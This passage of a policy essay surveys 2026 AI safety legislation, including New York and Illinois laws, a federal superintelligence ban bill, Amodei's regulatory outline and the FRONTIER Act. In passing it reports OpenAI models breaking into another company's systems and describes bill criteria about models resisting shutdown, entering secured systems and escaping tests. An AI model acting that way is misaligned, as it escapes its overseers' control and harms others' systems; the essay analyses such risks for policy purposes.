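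The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the same ban that California dropped, but creates a dedicated oversight office in New York's financial regulator to enforce the remaining rules. It also gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires independent audits. An auditor can check whether a company does what its published plan describes, which a reader of the plan can't. Opponents of SB 1047 had defeated an audit requirement in California, but the proposal was still available when Illinois took up the issue.

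Anthropic supported all three laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained in June that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. He wanted companies to disclose their tests and incidents first, and legislators to use that evidence to write stricter rules later. This sequence is sensible if the stricter rules arrive in time. It was also convenient for Anthropic, which already published much of what the laws require.

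### The Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it, but produced no immediate law. It did not say which legislature should act or how to recognise superintelligence. These omissions made the statement easy to sign, and its supporters included Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on superintelligence on 3 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in but before Coxon's resignation. The bill would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The statement's signatories had asked for a prohibition that could end once scientists and the public were satisfied, so some may think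 the bill goes too far.

The bill's drafters had to define superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Today's models already speed up AI research, and OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems. The bill could therefore ban products already on sale, rather than only a distant technology, depending on how many criteria a model has to meet.

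The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. Khanna co-sponsored the bill, though he had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. According to Crowell & Moring, he also plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. The ban is unlikely to become law while Trump, who would have to sign it, calls the danger a hoax.

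### Amodei's outline for a federal law

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government only to support an effort to develop tools for slowing down. Amodei's November outline developed that request into something closer to a bill. Apart from embedded evaluators and the speed limit on self-improvement, its provisions are as follows.

**Risk assessment** would begin when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that this is because an internal model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as one on sale. Companies would disclose serious incidents and give the sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.

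Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would carry out **testing and audits** for biological and cyber risks, loss of control and threats to national security.

**The power to block** would let an agency stop both releases and internal training runs when a model's capabilities had passed a threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Parekh considers the idea "close to a license to train", because the agency would not have to show that a disaster was imminent.

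**Liability** would remain as it is. Amodei writes that companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying the new rules should not protect them from lawsuits (thezvi quotes the passage and agrees). Amodei also wants regulation because he doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety.

**States** could keep or pass stricter laws in most areas, because federal law would set only a minimum.

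Amodei also argues that one company backing away from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is a strong argument for a law, and it also applies to Anthropic, which weakened its own promise in February.

### Anthropic's earlier proposal and Hassabis's standards body

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the power to block or deter dangerous deployments, with penalties that would rise with repeated violations and be tied to a company's worldwide revenue. In November, Amodei said a regulator should be able to stop training as well. If a model can escape from a test or help build its successor before release, a power that applies only from release can't prevent either.

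In June, Amodei compared the regulator he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. He would let either an agency or authorised private organisations do the testing. He also warned that the most powerful AI might eventually resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules.

Hassabis would give more of the regulatory work to the industry, through a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine brokers or ban them from the business. FINRA works because federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it and approves most of its rule changes.

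An AI version without those legal powers would be another voluntary forum. If Congress granted them, the body could act faster than an ordinary agency and hire people who understand the technology. It might also avoid some problems with competition law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed fixed commissions that would otherwise have been illegal price fixing, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them. But the capture argument is most persuasive against this kind of body, because the companies would help write their own rules.

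### The FRONTIER Act

Work on the main bill in the House of Representatives began before the break-in. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They later divided the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act.

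OpenAI disclosed the break-in that same week. In a statement released by Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, called the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." The sponsors could connect their bill to the event within days because they had already written it, which makes this the clearest example here of Kingdon's account.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a company's size. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a report when it releases the model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Those incidents include loss of control, apparently even if no one is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires that someone be hurt.

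Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would need a licensed organisation to assess their safeguards continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time.

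The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test would be hard to apply, because they would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic. A company could also justify a more dangerous model by making it more useful.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The maximum penalty would be $10 million a day for ignoring an order and $1 million a day for most other violations.

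| | Anthropic's proposal, June | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | At least one independent evaluator | Annual audits; continuous assessment of the largest developers | Testing by agencies or licensed organisations; embedded evaluators |
| What government could stop | Release | Development, release or internal use | Training or release |
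| When it could act | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Imminent catastrophic risk | Capabilities pass a threshold without matching safeguards |
| Stricter state laws | Cancelled only if the federal law is as strong as Anthropic's proposal | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk | Allowed in most areas |

The bill's power to suspend a model would help in an emergency such as a worse version of July's break-in. It would not slow development, because a company could keep improving its models as fast as it liked until the danger was imminent. Amodei's version could slow development well before then, but only if the agency set the thresholds low enough.

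### How critics changed the bill

Critics of the FRONTIER Act have influenced its text more than critics of AI companies usually influence the companies. The advocacy group Public Knowledge objected that the June draft would override too many state laws, and offered to work with the sponsors. The sponsors then narrowed the clause to catastrophic risks and left states free to regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This account comes from the office of Trahan, a sponsor, but the text did change. Public Knowledge now supports the bill.

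Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) pointed out that the bill would still block state rules immediately, while the system of licensed assessors would take years to set up. The bill also set no end date for the block. ARI's objection is useful to a drafter because it identifies a specific clause and a period when nobody would be checking.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version under which stricter state laws would survive. This deals with ARI's objection, which hadn't changed since July. But it came only after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November, which left Trahan with less need for Republican support.

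Supporters of federal preemption also have a reasonable case. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said on 1 December that conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That matters less for rules on frontier models, which apply only to a few very large companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress adopt the strongest protections that states have already passed. If it did, the public would lose little by having a single national standard.

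### Where the federal proposals stood in early December

As of 3 December, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By the end of November, Trahan had released only a summary of her new version, and Obernolte had not signed on. She may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

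In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The main provision of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped was a duty of care. A year before the Senate draft, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test every model above 10²⁶ FLOP before its release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

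Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. The Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority stop most bills. They would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump.

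Restrictions on chip exports may pass sooner. Amodei supports three bills on the subject, and House leaders from both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The part of his programme closest to becoming law would therefore constrain Chinese developers, not Anthropic or its American rivals.

### From complaint to result

| Complaint | Specific measure | Who could adopt it | Result by 3 December 2026 |
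|---|---|---|---|
| Labs are building AI they can't control (2023) | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | AI labs or governments | No halt; a reporting order, later cancelled |
| OpenAI silences former staff (2024) | Release them from their agreements | OpenAI | Done within weeks |
| Employees can't warn about legal dangers (2024) | Protection for reports about risk | Companies, states or Congress | Law in California for some employees |
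| Developers may release dangerous models (2024) | Reasonable care, audits and shutdown, in SB 1047 | California's legislature and governor | Vetoed |
| Safety practices are secret (2025) | Published plans and incident reports, in SB 53 | California's legislature and governor | In force since January 2026 |
| Nobody should build superintelligence yet (2025) | A prohibition with two conditions; later, a permanent ban | Congress and the president | Bill introduced, no law |
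| AI is advancing faster than safety (2026) | Thresholds, testing and power to stop training | Congress and the president | No law; FRONTIER Act being rewritten |

### Whether specific proposals do better

Even specific proposals often fail to become law. CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, and 131 of them, or about 12%, became law. Most of the bills had nothing to do with frontier models, but all of them named duties.

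SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and went to the same governor, and both were detailed. SB 53 required much less of companies, which is probably the main reason Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047. But the politics had also changed. Newsom had an expert report to rely on, Anthropic fully endorsed the bill, and in July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Comparing the two bills can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

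Utah's HB 286 better shows how much politics matters, because it resembled SB 53. It would have applied to developers that trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. The bill also would have required child protection plans for popular chatbots.

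A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate. Utah's Republican legislators had reason to care about a letter from a Republican White House. California's Democratic governor could gain from defying one, so much the same text became law there.

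These cases are too few for a firm rule, and anyone who chose them after seeing the results could find a pattern. They do suggest that whether a measure is adopted depends more on its cost and the number of people who can block it than on how detailed it is. OpenAI could release its former employees at little expense and without anyone else's approval. SB 53 needed the approval of a legislature and a governor, and required large developers to produce documents that several already published. A federal power to stop training would be expensive for the companies and would need the approval of both houses of Congress and, in practice, the president.

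Detailed proposals still help because they let people respond quickly and can be reused. Without the June draft, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have had nothing to introduce in the week of OpenAI's disclosure. SB 1047's audit provisions have since reappeared in Illinois and in Congress. The bill's author, Wiener, takes a seat in the House in January, and his agenda includes independently verified safety standards. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, defeated a sitting state senator in a primary four months after the White House's letter and plans to introduce the bill again next year.
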